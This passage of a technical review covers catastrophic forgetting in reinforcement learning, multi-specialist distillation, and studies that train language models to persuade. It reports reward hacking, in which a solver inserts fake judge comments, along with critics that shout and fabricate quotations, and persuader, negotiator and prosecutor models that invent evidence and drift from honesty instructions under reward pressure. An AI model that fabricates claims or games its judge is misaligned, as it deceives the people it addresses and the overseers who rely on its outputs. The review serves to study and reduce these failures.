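| Imitation | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 |

These averages include the last task, which the model had no chance to forget, so the average loss on the earlier tasks alone is a quarter larger. The model trained with GRPO ended at 15.3% accuracy on navigation, down from 20.8% before any training.

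Luo and colleagues conclude that the usual KL penalty fails to prevent forgetting, but it would be fairer to call it unreliable. It cut GRPO's loss by four points in this table, but they report that the benefit was inconsistent across the three model sizes they tested and that the penalty always slowed learning.

The training sequence also damaged skills the model already had. The model's average on 11 outside scores fell from 59.5 to 53.1 with GRPO, 50.9 with GSPO and 44.9 with imitation. With CPO the average rose to 64.3, but the score on RealworldQA, a test of questions about everyday scenes, fell from 68.2 to 49.4.

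Lou and colleagues used even longer sequences. They trained a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model on 200 classes of images from ImageNet-R, 20 classes at a time, with five examples of each. By the end, accuracy on earlier classes had fallen an average of 39.8 points from its best with imitation and 20.0 points with GRPO.

They noticed that equally correct answers could differ greatly in how far they departed from the previous task's policy. Their method, Retention-aware Policy Optimization (RaPO), therefore adds a reward for staying close to it:

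retention reward = 0.5 × e^(−20 × drift)

Drift is the average log-ratio per token between the current policy and the previous one, with negative values set to zero. If two correct answers each earn one point and have drifts of 0.01 and 0.1 nats, a bonus for low drift brings their total rewards to 1.41 and 1.07, so training favors the first. A wrong answer can't get more than 0.5, even with no drift. RaPO also carries its estimate of the rewards' spread from one task to the next, which avoids sudden changes in the size of the updates.

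RaPO reduced forgetting on ImageNet-R to 4.7 points and raised final accuracy from 74.7% to 85.9%. Training on all the classes together reached 91.5%. On photographs of bird species, forgetting was still 19.1 points with RaPO, compared with 45.5 with GRPO.

Lou and colleagues attribute GRPO's forgetting to the fact that it doesn't favor low-drift answers over high-drift ones. They tested this on groups in which every answer was correct. Rewarding only the low-drift answers reduced forgetting, and rewarding only the high-drift ones increased it. But ordinary GRPO learns nothing from these groups, because their rewards are all equal, so both versions added a pressure that it doesn't have. The test shows that controlling drift can change forgetting, but not that drift in those groups caused it.

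RaPO measures drift on the new task's images, which seems to be what Luo and colleagues warn against. But in all of its tasks the model names what is in a picture, so the tasks are much more alike than navigation and reading financial charts are.

### Different settings, and one real disagreement

Set side by side, the measurements conflict less than the titles suggest. Losses are in percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

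| Model and training | Old skills tested | Loss with imitation | Loss with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, one new task (Chen and colleagues) | Other benchmarks | 27.8 to 38.5 | −0.5 to 3.4 |
| Qwen 7B, one new task (Chen and colleagues) | Other benchmarks | 5.6 to 29.2 | −0.3 to 0.2 |
| Qwen 4B, five tasks (Luo and colleagues) | The five tasks | 22.5 | 6.5 to 14.1 |
| Qwen 4B, five tasks (Luo and colleagues) | Outside benchmarks | 14.6 | 6.4 to 8.6 |
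| Qwen 2B, ten sets of classes (Lou and colleagues) | Earlier classes | 39.8 | 20.0 |
| Qwen 2B, six image styles (Lou and colleagues) | Earlier styles | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The reinforcement-learning figures for Luo and colleagues cover the ordinary methods and exclude CPO. The researchers define loss in slightly different ways, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. In every row, reinforcement learning causes less loss than imitation.

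How much a model forgets depends heavily on the setting. In the 2025 papers, the model trained on one new task and was mostly tested on well-established skills. In the 2026 papers, it trained on several tasks in a row, and the skills at risk included some it had only just learned from a few examples. Lou and colleagues found almost no forgetting when the style of the images changed but the classes stayed the same.

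The smallest model in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* lost its mathematical skill while training on text alone, so working with images doesn't fully explain such losses. That model had also just been trained on mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues treat the link between KL divergence on the new task and forgetting as a general law, while Luo and colleagues' argument implies that no such law can hold when tasks are far apart. Both can be partly right. Training that changes a model's behavior a lot on the new task has usually changed it a lot elsewhere, so the divergence is a useful warning. But as the two-number example showed, policies with the same divergence on the new task can differ widely on an old one.

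Training a finished model once to persuade most resembles the 2025 experiments, so large losses of general language ability are less likely than after imitation training. But those experiments used checkable answers and fairly short runs. A long run against a fallible judge could move the policy much farther from the starting model.

### Combining specialists in one model

Developers who want a model to have many skills increasingly avoid training those skills in sequence. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes merging specialists into one model as the typical recipe of 2026. The merging method is multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), which the Chinese company Xiaomi introduced in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). DeepSeek V4 uses more than ten teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*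 (2026). The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists twelve, including specialists in safety and in declining to answer.

Ma and colleagues set out the procedure. Developers first fine-tune one model on a broad range of examples. They make several copies and train each by reinforcement learning in a single domain, such as mathematics. They then freeze these specialists and use them to teach another copy of the original model, the student:

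1. The student answers a prompt from one of the domains.
2. The specialist for that domain computes the probability it would have given to each token of the student's answer.
3. An update makes a token more likely if the specialist gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if it gave a lower one.

The signal for each token is log(specialist's probability / student's probability). If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the specialist gave it 0.4, the signal is +0.69. Maximizing the average signal over the student's answers minimizes the reverse KL divergence from the specialist. MOPD therefore keeps the KL penalty, drops the task reward, and uses a different reference model for each domain. The student learns from its own text, as in reinforcement learning, but gets feedback on every token instead of one score at the end.

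In Ma and colleagues' comparison, the student scored 0.94 to joint training's 0.88 and kept at least 91% of the specialist's improvement in all three domains. It also needed far fewer samples than joint training, not counting those used to train the specialists. On the 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash, the student outscored the specialists on five of seven benchmarks. Its largest shortfall was 2.2 points, on instruction following.

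Those specialists had stayed fairly close to the student. Liang and colleagues used six specialists that had been through large-scale imitation training as well as reinforcement learning, and these had moved much farther from the student. Plain MOPD then recovered only 30% of the specialists' average improvement, and the student became worse than before at business tasks that require several steps and tools. Liang and colleagues' own recipe recovered 91%, or 97% after a short final stage aimed at general reasoning.

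Two features of the new recipe mattered most. The first was weighting each specialist equally. Plain MOPD averages the loss over all tokens, so domains with long answers dominate the training, and using that average in the new recipe lowered recovery by 30.6 points. The second was an additional teacher, a frozen copy of the model from which distillation began, which supervised questions the original student could already answer. Removing it lowered recovery by 30.5 points, and the student's KL divergence from its starting point kept rising past 0.3 instead of leveling off near 0.12. Starting from an average of the student's and specialists' weights raised recovery by another 20 points, although that average was a poor final model by itself.

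*Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) reports a less favorable result. In Qwen3.5 models of three sizes, the MOPD student did no better than a student taught only by the best specialist, and it gained little of the mathematics specialist's advantage. Feedback on instruction following varied several times as much as feedback on mathematics and dominated the updates. Rescaling each domain's feedback by its spread improved the result, mainly by reducing the influence of instruction-following feedback.

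These results are good evidence that MOPD can combine skills, but weak evidence that it protects skills nobody thought to include. Ma et al. and Liang et al. report scores only in the domains for which they had specialists, so a student model that lost its Norwegian would get the same scores.

The frozen copy could help here if developers also used it on prompts outside those domains. Liang and colleagues note that Nemotron 3 Ultra uses an earlier version of the student as the teacher in areas no specialist covers. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes a similar setup in MiMo-V2.5. For a model trained to persuade, the persuasion specialist would teach on persuasion prompts and the original model on all others. This should protect arithmetic reasonably well, but if the specialist fabricates evidence, the student will learn to fabricate it too.

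## Training a model to persuade

How developers score persuasion largely determines whether a model trained to persuade learns to fabricate. They have tried several scoring methods, partly because they train these models for different reasons.

One reason to train a model to persuade is to find out how much AI could influence people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had models argue about politics with 76,977 people to see what makes a model more convincing. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) studied the same ability more cheaply by training a small model to change other models' opinions.

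Other researchers want an agent that does the persuading. In *Refine and Imitate*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2020) built a chatbot that asks for donations to charity. In *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an agent for the Chinese travel platform Fliggy that phones hotels to ask for lower prices. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2026) trained general-purpose persuaders that could be used in customer service, among other things.

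Debate training uses persuasion to check answers. Two models argue before a judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's mistakes and let the judge assess answers it couldn't have worked out alone. Radhakrishnan (2023) describes an early attempt in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report a much larger one at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward.

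| Study | What the persuasion reward measures | What protects the language |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Use of a known persuasion strategy | Penalties for repetition, contradiction and length; a KL term |
| Han and colleagues | Change in a model listener's agreement | Format rewards; penalties for repetition and length; KL penalty, β = 0.001 |
| Cheng and You | Change in a model listener's stance | KL penalty, β = 0.001 |
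| Zeng and colleagues | Likeness to replies that annotators preferred | A judge and fixed rules that scale the reward; no KL penalty |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Predicted change in a person's opinion | The reward only selects among an existing model's replies |
| Radhakrishnan | A judge's confidence in the assigned answer | A preference-model score, later found unnecessary |
| Kenton and colleagues | Share of a judge's votes | Format penalties; a word limit on the critic |

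None of the first five rewards includes a general check on whether the persuader's claims are true.

### Penalizing repetition and contradiction

Shi and colleagues' donation chatbot is now mainly of historical interest. They started from a GPT-2 model trained on 1,017 conversations in which one person asked another to give to Save the Children. The chatbot's most obvious faults were repeating itself and forgetting what people had told it. At each turn of a human conversation, the model wrote ten candidate replies, and a program checked them for repetition and contradiction.

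The program counted a candidate as a repeat if the words it shared with an earlier sentence made up at least half of the words found in either, unless the other person had asked to hear something again. The program also kept a short profile of each speaker to catch contradictions, such as thanking someone for a donation they had just refused.

The reply the human had actually given received 10 points. An acceptable candidate received 2 points, or 3 if it used a known persuasion strategy such as an emotional appeal. A repetitive or contradictory candidate received −2. Replies longer than 50 tokens lost 3 points. A KL term kept the policy close to the original model.

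Shi and colleagues had first tried to reward persuasiveness more directly, with a classifier that imitated one expert's choices among candidate replies. The classifier was right 79.4% of the time but tended to favor common sentences, so the policy learned to write them all the time. Even after they dropped that reward, the KL term didn't stop the drift. Perplexity on held-out human conversations improved and then got worse, so they stopped training after 35 conversations.

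They still used the classifier after training, to choose among candidates that had passed the repetition and contradiction checks. Fifty people talked to each version of the chatbot and rated it from 1 to 5:

| Version | Not repetitive | Consistent | Persuasive | People who gave | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.17 | 3.95 | 2.33 | 50% | $0.33 |
| With checks and classifier | 3.78 | 3.98 | 2.72 | 72% | $0.62 |
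| With checks, classifier and reinforcement learning | 3.50 | 4.17 | 2.98 | 61% | $0.53 |

Reinforcement learning improved the ratings for consistency and persuasiveness, but the version without it raised more money and people found it less repetitive. The samples are too small to show which version was better, since the 11-point gap in the share of people who donated has a standard error of about 9 points. Most of the improvement in donations had already come from choosing among replies.

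The bonus for persuasion strategies could also reward the chatbot for making things up. In one printed conversation, it says that it has a daughter and knows what it is like to go to bed hungry. Shi and colleagues highlight this as a "personal story", one of the strategies they wanted to encourage. The sentence is fluent and contradicts nothing in the profile, so none of the penalties would apply.

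### Rewarding a change of mind

Han and colleagues reward the persuader for what happens to the listener. The listener is another language model, which they instruct to start out opposed to the claim. After each exchange, it rates its agreement with the claim from 0 to 4, and then its agreement with the opposite claim, because models sometimes agree with both. The two ratings make one score between 0 and 1:

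S = 0.5 + (agreement with claim − agreement with opposite) / 8

If the listener rates the claim 1 and its opposite 3, S is 0.25. If both ratings are 2 after the persuader's message, S has risen to 0.5. Han and colleagues divide a rise by the largest possible rise, so this message earns 0.25/0.75 = 0.33. An equal rise from 0.75 to 1 would earn more, 0.25/0.25 = 1, because they consider a listener who already mostly agrees harder to persuade further. They divide a fall by the largest possible fall, so a message that lowers S from 0.25 to 0 earns −1.

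The total reward also includes rewards for format and penalties for repetition and length, each with a weight of 0.1. The repetition penalty applies when more than 10% of a message's eight-token runs also occurred in the persuader's earlier messages. This penalty is very small. A message that copied an earlier one completely would lose (1 − 0.1) × 0.1 = 0.09 points. If it still moved the listener by the smallest possible step, from 0.25 to 0.375, it would gain 0.167 and score higher than a new argument that didn't move the listener.

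Ordinary reinforcement learning made the persuader more repetitive late in training, with up to 12% overlap between consecutive turns. The penalty for a 12% overlap is only 0.002 points.

The full ToMAP system reduced repetition by giving the persuader more material for its arguments. Before each turn, the persuader lists three claims its opponent might believe, and a small classifier estimates how strongly the opponent believes each one. The claims and estimates then go into the persuader's prompt. With the same repetition penalty, the arguments stayed varied throughout training.

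The KL penalty was probably too weak to have much effect. At β = 0.001, the smallest possible increase in reward from 0.25 offsets the penalty for 167 nats of divergence, whereas Ziegler and colleagues held their sentiment policy to 10 nats, though on much shorter texts. Training for only 200 steps at a low learning rate may have done more to preserve the model's language ability. Han and colleagues did not train a version without the penalty, so there is no direct evidence either way.

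They trained 3-billion-parameter models against a Qwen listener and then tested them on two unfamiliar listeners. These are the average rises in agreement, in percentage points, for the persuader that began as a Qwen model:

| Persuader | Qwen listener, used in training | Llama listener | Phi-4 listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
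| ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |

Training made the persuader more convincing to the listener it had practiced on and to Llama, but reinforcement learning alone made it less convincing to Phi-4 than it was before training. Testing only on the training listener would have missed this drop. When the persuader began as a Llama model, its effect on Phi-4 instead rose from 19.2 to 28.6 points.

None of the listeners were people. Han and colleagues asked human experts to read 100 conversations and judge the listener's final attitude, and the experts agreed with the listener's own rating 78% of the time. This shows the listener's ratings usually match what it wrote, but a person in its place might not have changed their mind.

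### Persuasion without lying, in theory

Cheng and You base their training on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how someone can influence a decision by choosing which information to reveal. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 30% chance that a product is good, and will buy only if the chance is at least 50%. The seller commits in advance to a test that every good product passes and that three in seven bad ones pass. The product passes 60% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6). A product that passes has a 0.3/0.6, or 50%, chance of being good, which is just enough for the buyer to buy it. The buyer therefore buys 60% of the time instead of never, even while knowing exactly how the test works.

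The seller in this theory must stick to the announced test, but Cheng and You's reward doesn't require the language model to do the same. The reward is the score of the listener's final stance, on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support, minus the score expected from the listener's initial beliefs. The model therefore gets the same reward for moving the listener with an invented statistic as with a real one. Cheng and You's description of their framework as focused on truthful persuasion fits the theory better than the training.

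A 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to persuade an 8-billion-parameter Llama listener. Over three rounds of conversation, the untrained model moved this listener by an average of 0.21 points and the trained one by 0.38. The improvement carried over to a Mistral listener, from 1.34 to 1.67 points with the better of two training algorithms, but only slightly to a Qwen listener, from 0.80 to 0.87. These scores depended more on how easily the listener was persuaded than on the training, so the size of a persuasion gain means little without knowing which listener was used.

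The KL weight was 0.001 in every run. As with ToMAP, the results cannot show what the penalty contributed.

### Three rewards for negotiating with hotels

Besides persuading a hotel, Fliggy's agent must keep track of several prices in one call, stay within its authority and recognize when the hotel has already agreed. The system, REPO (Reward-Enhanced Policy Optimization), combines three rewards. A preference model, trained on 6,632 examples, scores how closely a reply resembles those that annotators preferred. A language-model judge deducts points for faults, such as 20 for offering services outside the agent's role and 30 for treating silence as agreement. Fixed rules catch mixed languages, repeated scripts, leaked reasoning, broken formatting and excessive length.

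Zeng and colleagues do not add these scores together. They add the judge's score to the rules' score, limit the sum E to between −100 and 100, and use it to scale the preference score R:

- **If R is positive:** reward = R × (1 + E/100)
- **If R is negative:** reward = R × (1 − E/100)

Suppose the preference model gives a reply 2 points, the judge deducts 30 and the rules deduct 20. E is −50, so the reward is 1, half the preference score. If the preference score were −2, the same deductions would make the reward −3.

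A tidy reply with a preference score of zero earns no points for tidiness, which removes the incentive for the careful non-attempts described earlier. But a high preference score can still make up for a reply's faults. A reply with a preference score of 4 and an E of −50 gets 2 points, more than a faultless reply with a preference score of 1.5. In this respect, the formula behaves more like a weighted sum than a minimum standard.

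REPO uses no KL penalty and no reference model. Zeng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Removing the added parameters restores the original model, so Fliggy could still use that model for other jobs even if the negotiator lost its general skills.

Three experts rated 30 real conversations from 1 to 5. REPO averaged 4.63, GRPO 4.30 and the untrained model 3.43. Ordinary PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm REPO most resembles, scored lower than the untrained model. Of 45 conversations collected because an earlier model had made mistakes in them, REPO fixed 75.56% without introducing another problem, compared with 33.33% for PPO. These results suggest that the judge and the rules helped a great deal, but Zeng and colleagues do not report results with only one of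 them removed.

They also ran GRPO with and without a reference model. GRPO failed to learn with the reference model, so their GRPO results come from the version without it. They don't give the weight of the reference-model penalty, and too strong a penalty would also prevent learning.

In live use, REPO persuaded hotels to accept 25.26% of the requested price changes, compared with 19.32% for Fliggy's existing system. The share of hotels that responded after the agent's opening line rose from 46.72% to 58.86%. The test covered 9,653 conversations, so the improvement is well established. However, the older system was not an end-to-end language model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

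The agent's prompt instructs it not to make things up and lists the current price and the target price as the only facts it knows. Yet in one example, the agent tells an e-sports hotel that several nearby e-sports hotels have already lowered their prices, which the printed prompt doesn't mention. Zeng and colleagues present this reply as better than the human-written answer and praise it as a pitch that takes competitors into account. If annotators also liked replies of this kind, the preference model would have rewarded the agent for writing them.

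### Choosing replies instead of changing the model

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how well language models persuade people. UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for two to ten turns, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations covered 707 issues across three experiments.

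Researchers tried two ways of making a model more persuasive. The first was to fine-tune it to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This added only 0.26 points to the model's effect on people, which could easily be noise.

For the second method, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made two open Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive. The 8-billion-parameter model went from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. For models that their developers had already trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.63 points. The researchers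 suggest that those models' replies vary less, which gives the reward model less to choose between.

Although the paper calls both methods post-training, the reward model only chose among the persuading model's replies and never updated that model. Selection alone can't cause forgetting, because it leaves the parameters unchanged. Turning off the reward model restores the original behavior at once. The drawback is that the persuading model has to write at least 12 replies for every one it sends.

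Selecting each reply from 12 candidates changes what people see, but it can't make any reply more than 12 times as likely as it was under the original model. People will therefore almost never see gibberish if the original model almost never writes it. The KL divergence from the original model is at most ln 12 − 11/12, or about 1.57 nats per turn, and at most about 11 nats over a typical seven-turn conversation.

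Honesty has much less protection. The next table shows how often the toy persuader would send each message if its judge picked the best of 12:

| Message | One message | Best of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest argument | 90% | 28.2% |
| Fabrication | 9.99% | 71.6% |
| Gibberish | 0.01% | 0.12% |

The model sends an honest argument only when all 12 messages are honest. It has not changed and its prose is fine, but most of what it sends is now false.

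A study with real people found a somewhat similar effect, though the reasons for it are less clear. The researchers checked 466,769 claims that the models had made, and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, which ran the study with several universities, includes selection by the reward model among those methods. It also warns against concluding that false claims are more persuasive. A model that makes more claims in a conversation may run out of facts it knows well.

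The number of claims explains only part of the effect. Across the prompts the researchers gave the models, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Selection added an average of 1.15 claims to the Llama models' conversations. At that rate, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain, so the reward model was probably also selecting replies for other qualities.

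### Debating in front of a judge

Radhakrishnan trained a version of Claude 2 to argue for both possible answers to a reading question. The judge, another version of Claude 2, could not see the passage and had to rely on the arguments. The debaters could quote the passage, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Radhakrishnan instructed the judge to trust only those. This is a simple protection against fabricated quotations, but it doesn't catch genuine ones that are misleading out of context.

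A debater's reward was the judge's logit for that debater's answer minus its logit for the opposing answer. Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the judge gave one answer 80% and the other 20%, the debater arguing for the first received ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and the other received −1.39. A preference model, which rates responses for general quality, provided a second reward for each argument. This second reward proved unnecessary, since further experiments with the judge's reward alone gave qualitatively similar results.

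That is one of the few cases in which researchers training persuaders removed a preservation term and reported what happened. The run was short, though, and Radhakrishnan assessed argument quality by reading about 30 debates. In a version that also trained the judge, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% in 50 steps. A judge that saw only the questions and answers stayed at about 67%.

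Kenton and colleagues used competition mathematics, where they could check the judge's verdicts against correct answers. The same model writes a solution as the solver and argues that the solution is wrong as the critic. The judge is a weaker model that training never changes. It votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct, and if six votes go to the solver, the solver gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The reward does not use the correct answers.

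Without a critic, the solver learned to deceive the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or the critic into its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such comments, and by 60%, almost all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising.

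With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the sustained accuracy more important than the higher peak, because a developer without correct answers would not know when to stop training. However, for debate they also cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver. Slower updates probably delayed some of the reward hacking, so the comparison may overstate the critic's contribution.

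Other ways of helping the judge did worse. Asking it to choose between two solutions led to faster reward hacking, although comparison had helped Rosu and Wang with their auditing model. Requiring numbered steps lowered the solver's peak accuracy.

### When the critic shouts

The critic's language deteriorated. In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that it used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge rule against the solver because of what it called a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. Every word was ordinary English, so a language-modelling reward might not have penalized this style much. When the judge was deliberately weakened, the critic also routinely made up quotations from the solution it was criticizing.

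These critics already had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding it. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that removing a limit on language can ruin training, although the runs were preliminary and the measured damage was to the solver's mathematics.

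The limit applied only to what the judge could see. The critic could still look for mistakes in private reasoning of any length. But 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle mistake, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit could keep useful criticism from the judge. At 150 words the critic was also more aggressive than at lower limits, and it occasionally dominated the debate.

Prompt instructions did not work as a substitute for a limit. One version of the critic's prompt told it to be honest and to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often confirmed them. But its reward was higher whenever the judge rejected the solution, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. A prompt telling it to argue against every solution led to the same behavior. The prompts for ToMAP and Fliggy's agent also forbid unsupported claims. If no reward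 enforces that rule, a long enough training run could well teach the model to ignore it.

Google DeepMind can tolerate a dishonest critic because it plans to use only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defense lawyer, whose job is to make the strongest case regardless of the truth. But Fliggy's hotels and the people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments received the persuader's messages directly. A developer whose product also sends such messages to people would need to penalize false claims in them, as well as shouting and excessive length.

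## When fluent text misleads

A penalty on false claims has to be a separate term in the objective, because the terms that keep text fluent don't detect false claims. Suppose a prosecutor could say either "The constable found the clothes under the bed" or "The constable found a knife under the bed". A language model that scores only the wording would rate the two about equally likely, and a coherence rater would find both coherent. Only someone with the constable's testimony can tell which is false. Giving the scoring model that testimony would help a little, since it would then assign the sentence about the clothes a higher probability, but it would also give a lower score to every fair inference that the testimony doesn't state.

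Adding a fluency term to the reward can even make lying the highest-scoring option. In the toy example, only gibberish outscored the fabrication. A moderate language-modelling reward eliminates the gibberish, which leaves the fabrication with the highest score. A minimum standard of coherence has the same effect.

Suppose someone can recognize the fabrication and deducts 0.3 from its score, lowering it from 0.8 to 0.5, the same as the honest argument's. Under the KL penalty at β = 0.1, fabrication falls from 69% of messages to about 10%, and honest argument rises from 31% to about 89%. Since the two messages now have the same score, the policy returns to the reference model's ratio of nine honest arguments to one fabrication. Getting fabrication below 1% would require a deduction of about 0.54.

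The judge's average score falls from 0.71 to 0.54, barely above the untrained model's 0.53. Nearly all of the toy persuader's improvement had come from lying, and it has no better honest argument to learn. A real model might have one, so experiments are needed to measure how much persuasiveness a model loses when it has to be honest.

### A prosecutor rewarded for convictions

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, built a game from 1,221 criminal trials held at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. One language model plays the prosecutor and another plays the juror. Each case has a numbered list of evidence that only the prosecutor can see. The prosecutor makes three arguments for conviction, and after each one the juror reports a probability that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor can choose which evidence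 to reveal, but its prompt tells it to be honest about what it presents.

The reward is the juror's final probability of guilt minus the initial one, plus a small bonus for correct format. Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on 1,121 of the cases, using GRPO for 100 steps, and tested them on the other 100. A neutral juror starts at 50%, and a stubborn one starts at 10% and is told to demand overwhelming evidence.

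A language model audited each game for 42 persuasion strategies that the prosecutor might have used to get convictions. Eleven of these were classed as misaligned. Four distort the facts, such as inventing evidence or misreporting a real item, and seven are coercive, such as threatening the juror or dictating what it should believe. The auditor couldn't reliably spot fabrication when asked to directly, so it was asked instead to list every specific, checkable fact that appears nowhere in the evidence, such as a named witness, a document or a date. The count excludes unjustified inferences and claims that something is missing ("there is no alibi"), so it is, if anything, too low.

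Training against the stubborn juror raised Qwen3-4B's average belief shift from 0.49 to 0.86. Qwen3-8B started at 0.37 and reached the same level. A shift of 0.86 moves the juror's belief from 10% to 96%. Fabrications also rose, from about one per game to more than six. Nearly every game contained at least one after training against the stubborn juror, compared with 73% after training against the neutral one. Fabrication also carried over to two games the models had not trained on, in which a seller describes a house and a nutritionist gives advice.

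In one case, two men are accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. After the first argument, the juror is at 45%. The trained Qwen3-4B then writes that the police have found a confession in one defendant's handwriting, and that surveillance video from a public house shows both men entering at 8:17 p.m. Neither is in the evidence, and the trial took place before 1914, when courts had no surveillance video. The argument would still score well on fluency because it is in clear, ordinary English.

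The juror's prompt makes this kind of lie unusually effective. According to the prompt, the prosecutor may withhold evidence, but whatever the prosecutor reveals is always true. A juror who believes that ought to convict on a written confession, while a person might have asked about the camera. Model jurors may also differ from people more generally. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found only slight agreement between language models and people on which arguments change minds. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. Invented experts and documents are signs of credibility, so the sixfold rise may overstate what training against human jurors would produce.

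### The KL penalty was already there

Wei and colleagues' main text describes the reward without mentioning a KL penalty, but their appendix lists a KL coefficient of 0.01. So the prosecutor learned to fabricate despite a penalty meant to keep it close to the original model.

If the penalty is subtracted from the reward, a fabrication that adds ten nats of divergence lowers the reward by 0.1, and an invented confession can easily move the juror by more than that. If the penalty is in the loss, as is usual with GRPO, the rescaling of the task reward makes it weaker still. The untrained models also fabricated about once per game, so fabricating more often added little to the penalty. A larger penalty coefficient would presumably have slowed the change, but Wei and colleagues used one value throughout.

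Both honest and deceptive arguments appear to have earned reward. Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 games, adjusting for the prompt, the prosecutor model and the difficulty of the case. Misrepresentation, coercion and fabrication were among the strategies most closely associated with a high final probability of guilt, but logical appeals also had a positive association. These correlations don't show how much adding a single lie would change a juror's estimate, but they suggest that the reward did not favor honest arguments over deceptive ones.

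Some of the fabrications may have been mistakes. Wei and colleagues showed the prosecutor models claims that the auditor had marked as fabricated and asked whether each was true according to the evidence. The further a model had been trained, the more fabrications it accepted as true. The models also made more errors when asked in the middle of a trial than when asked separately. Wei and colleagues conclude that the models partly lose the ability to recognize their own inventions. That is plausible, but the models may instead have learned to stand by claims they can still recognize as false. Their wrong answers, including the extra ones in the middle of a trial, fit either explanation.

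### What made the prosecutor more honest

Wei and colleagues tested four remedies, all with the stubborn juror. The easiest was a longer prompt that defined all 42 strategies and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. Before reinforcement learning, this prompt reduced the number of different misaligned strategies per game by 6.2% for Qwen3-4B and 13.8% for Qwen3-8B.

The next approach was to have the models imitate clean demonstrations before reinforcement learning. The researchers generated arguments for 200 cases and trained the models on 614 games in which the auditor found no misaligned strategy. When the demonstrations came from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model from OpenAI, misaligned strategies fell by 45.1% for Qwen3-4B and 16.4% for Qwen3-8B. When each model imitated its own clean games, misaligned strategies fell by 19.2% for Qwen3-4B and 27.2% for Qwen3-8B.

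Neither remedy lasted once training rewarded belief shift again. The models quickly went back to misaligned strategies, although those that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the rest. In one printed game, the prosecutor promises in its private reasoning to make no false claims. It then invents a threatening letter dated 1 November 1849 and says the letter was written a week before an assault that took place on 3 November.

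The third remedy changed the reward:

reward = belief shift + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of different misaligned strategies used

The penalty for using three misaligned strategies is 0.9, as much as the stubborn juror can move, but using just one can still raise the prosecutor's reward. If an invented confession takes the juror from 50% to 90% and the prosecutor does nothing else wrong, the prosecutor gains 0.4 and loses 0.3. The formula also penalizes each kind of strategy only once, so a second invented document adds no penalty. Deducting for each fabricated claim would fix this.

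The next table compares training with the penalty to training on belief shift alone. Each figure is the change from the start of training to the end. The first row comes from models given the ordinary prompt and the other two from models given the longer prompt, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Training | Misaligned strategies, 4B | Misaligned strategies, 8B | Belief shift, 4B | Belief shift, 8B |
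|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief shift alone, 100 steps | over +25% | over +25% | +76% | +132% |
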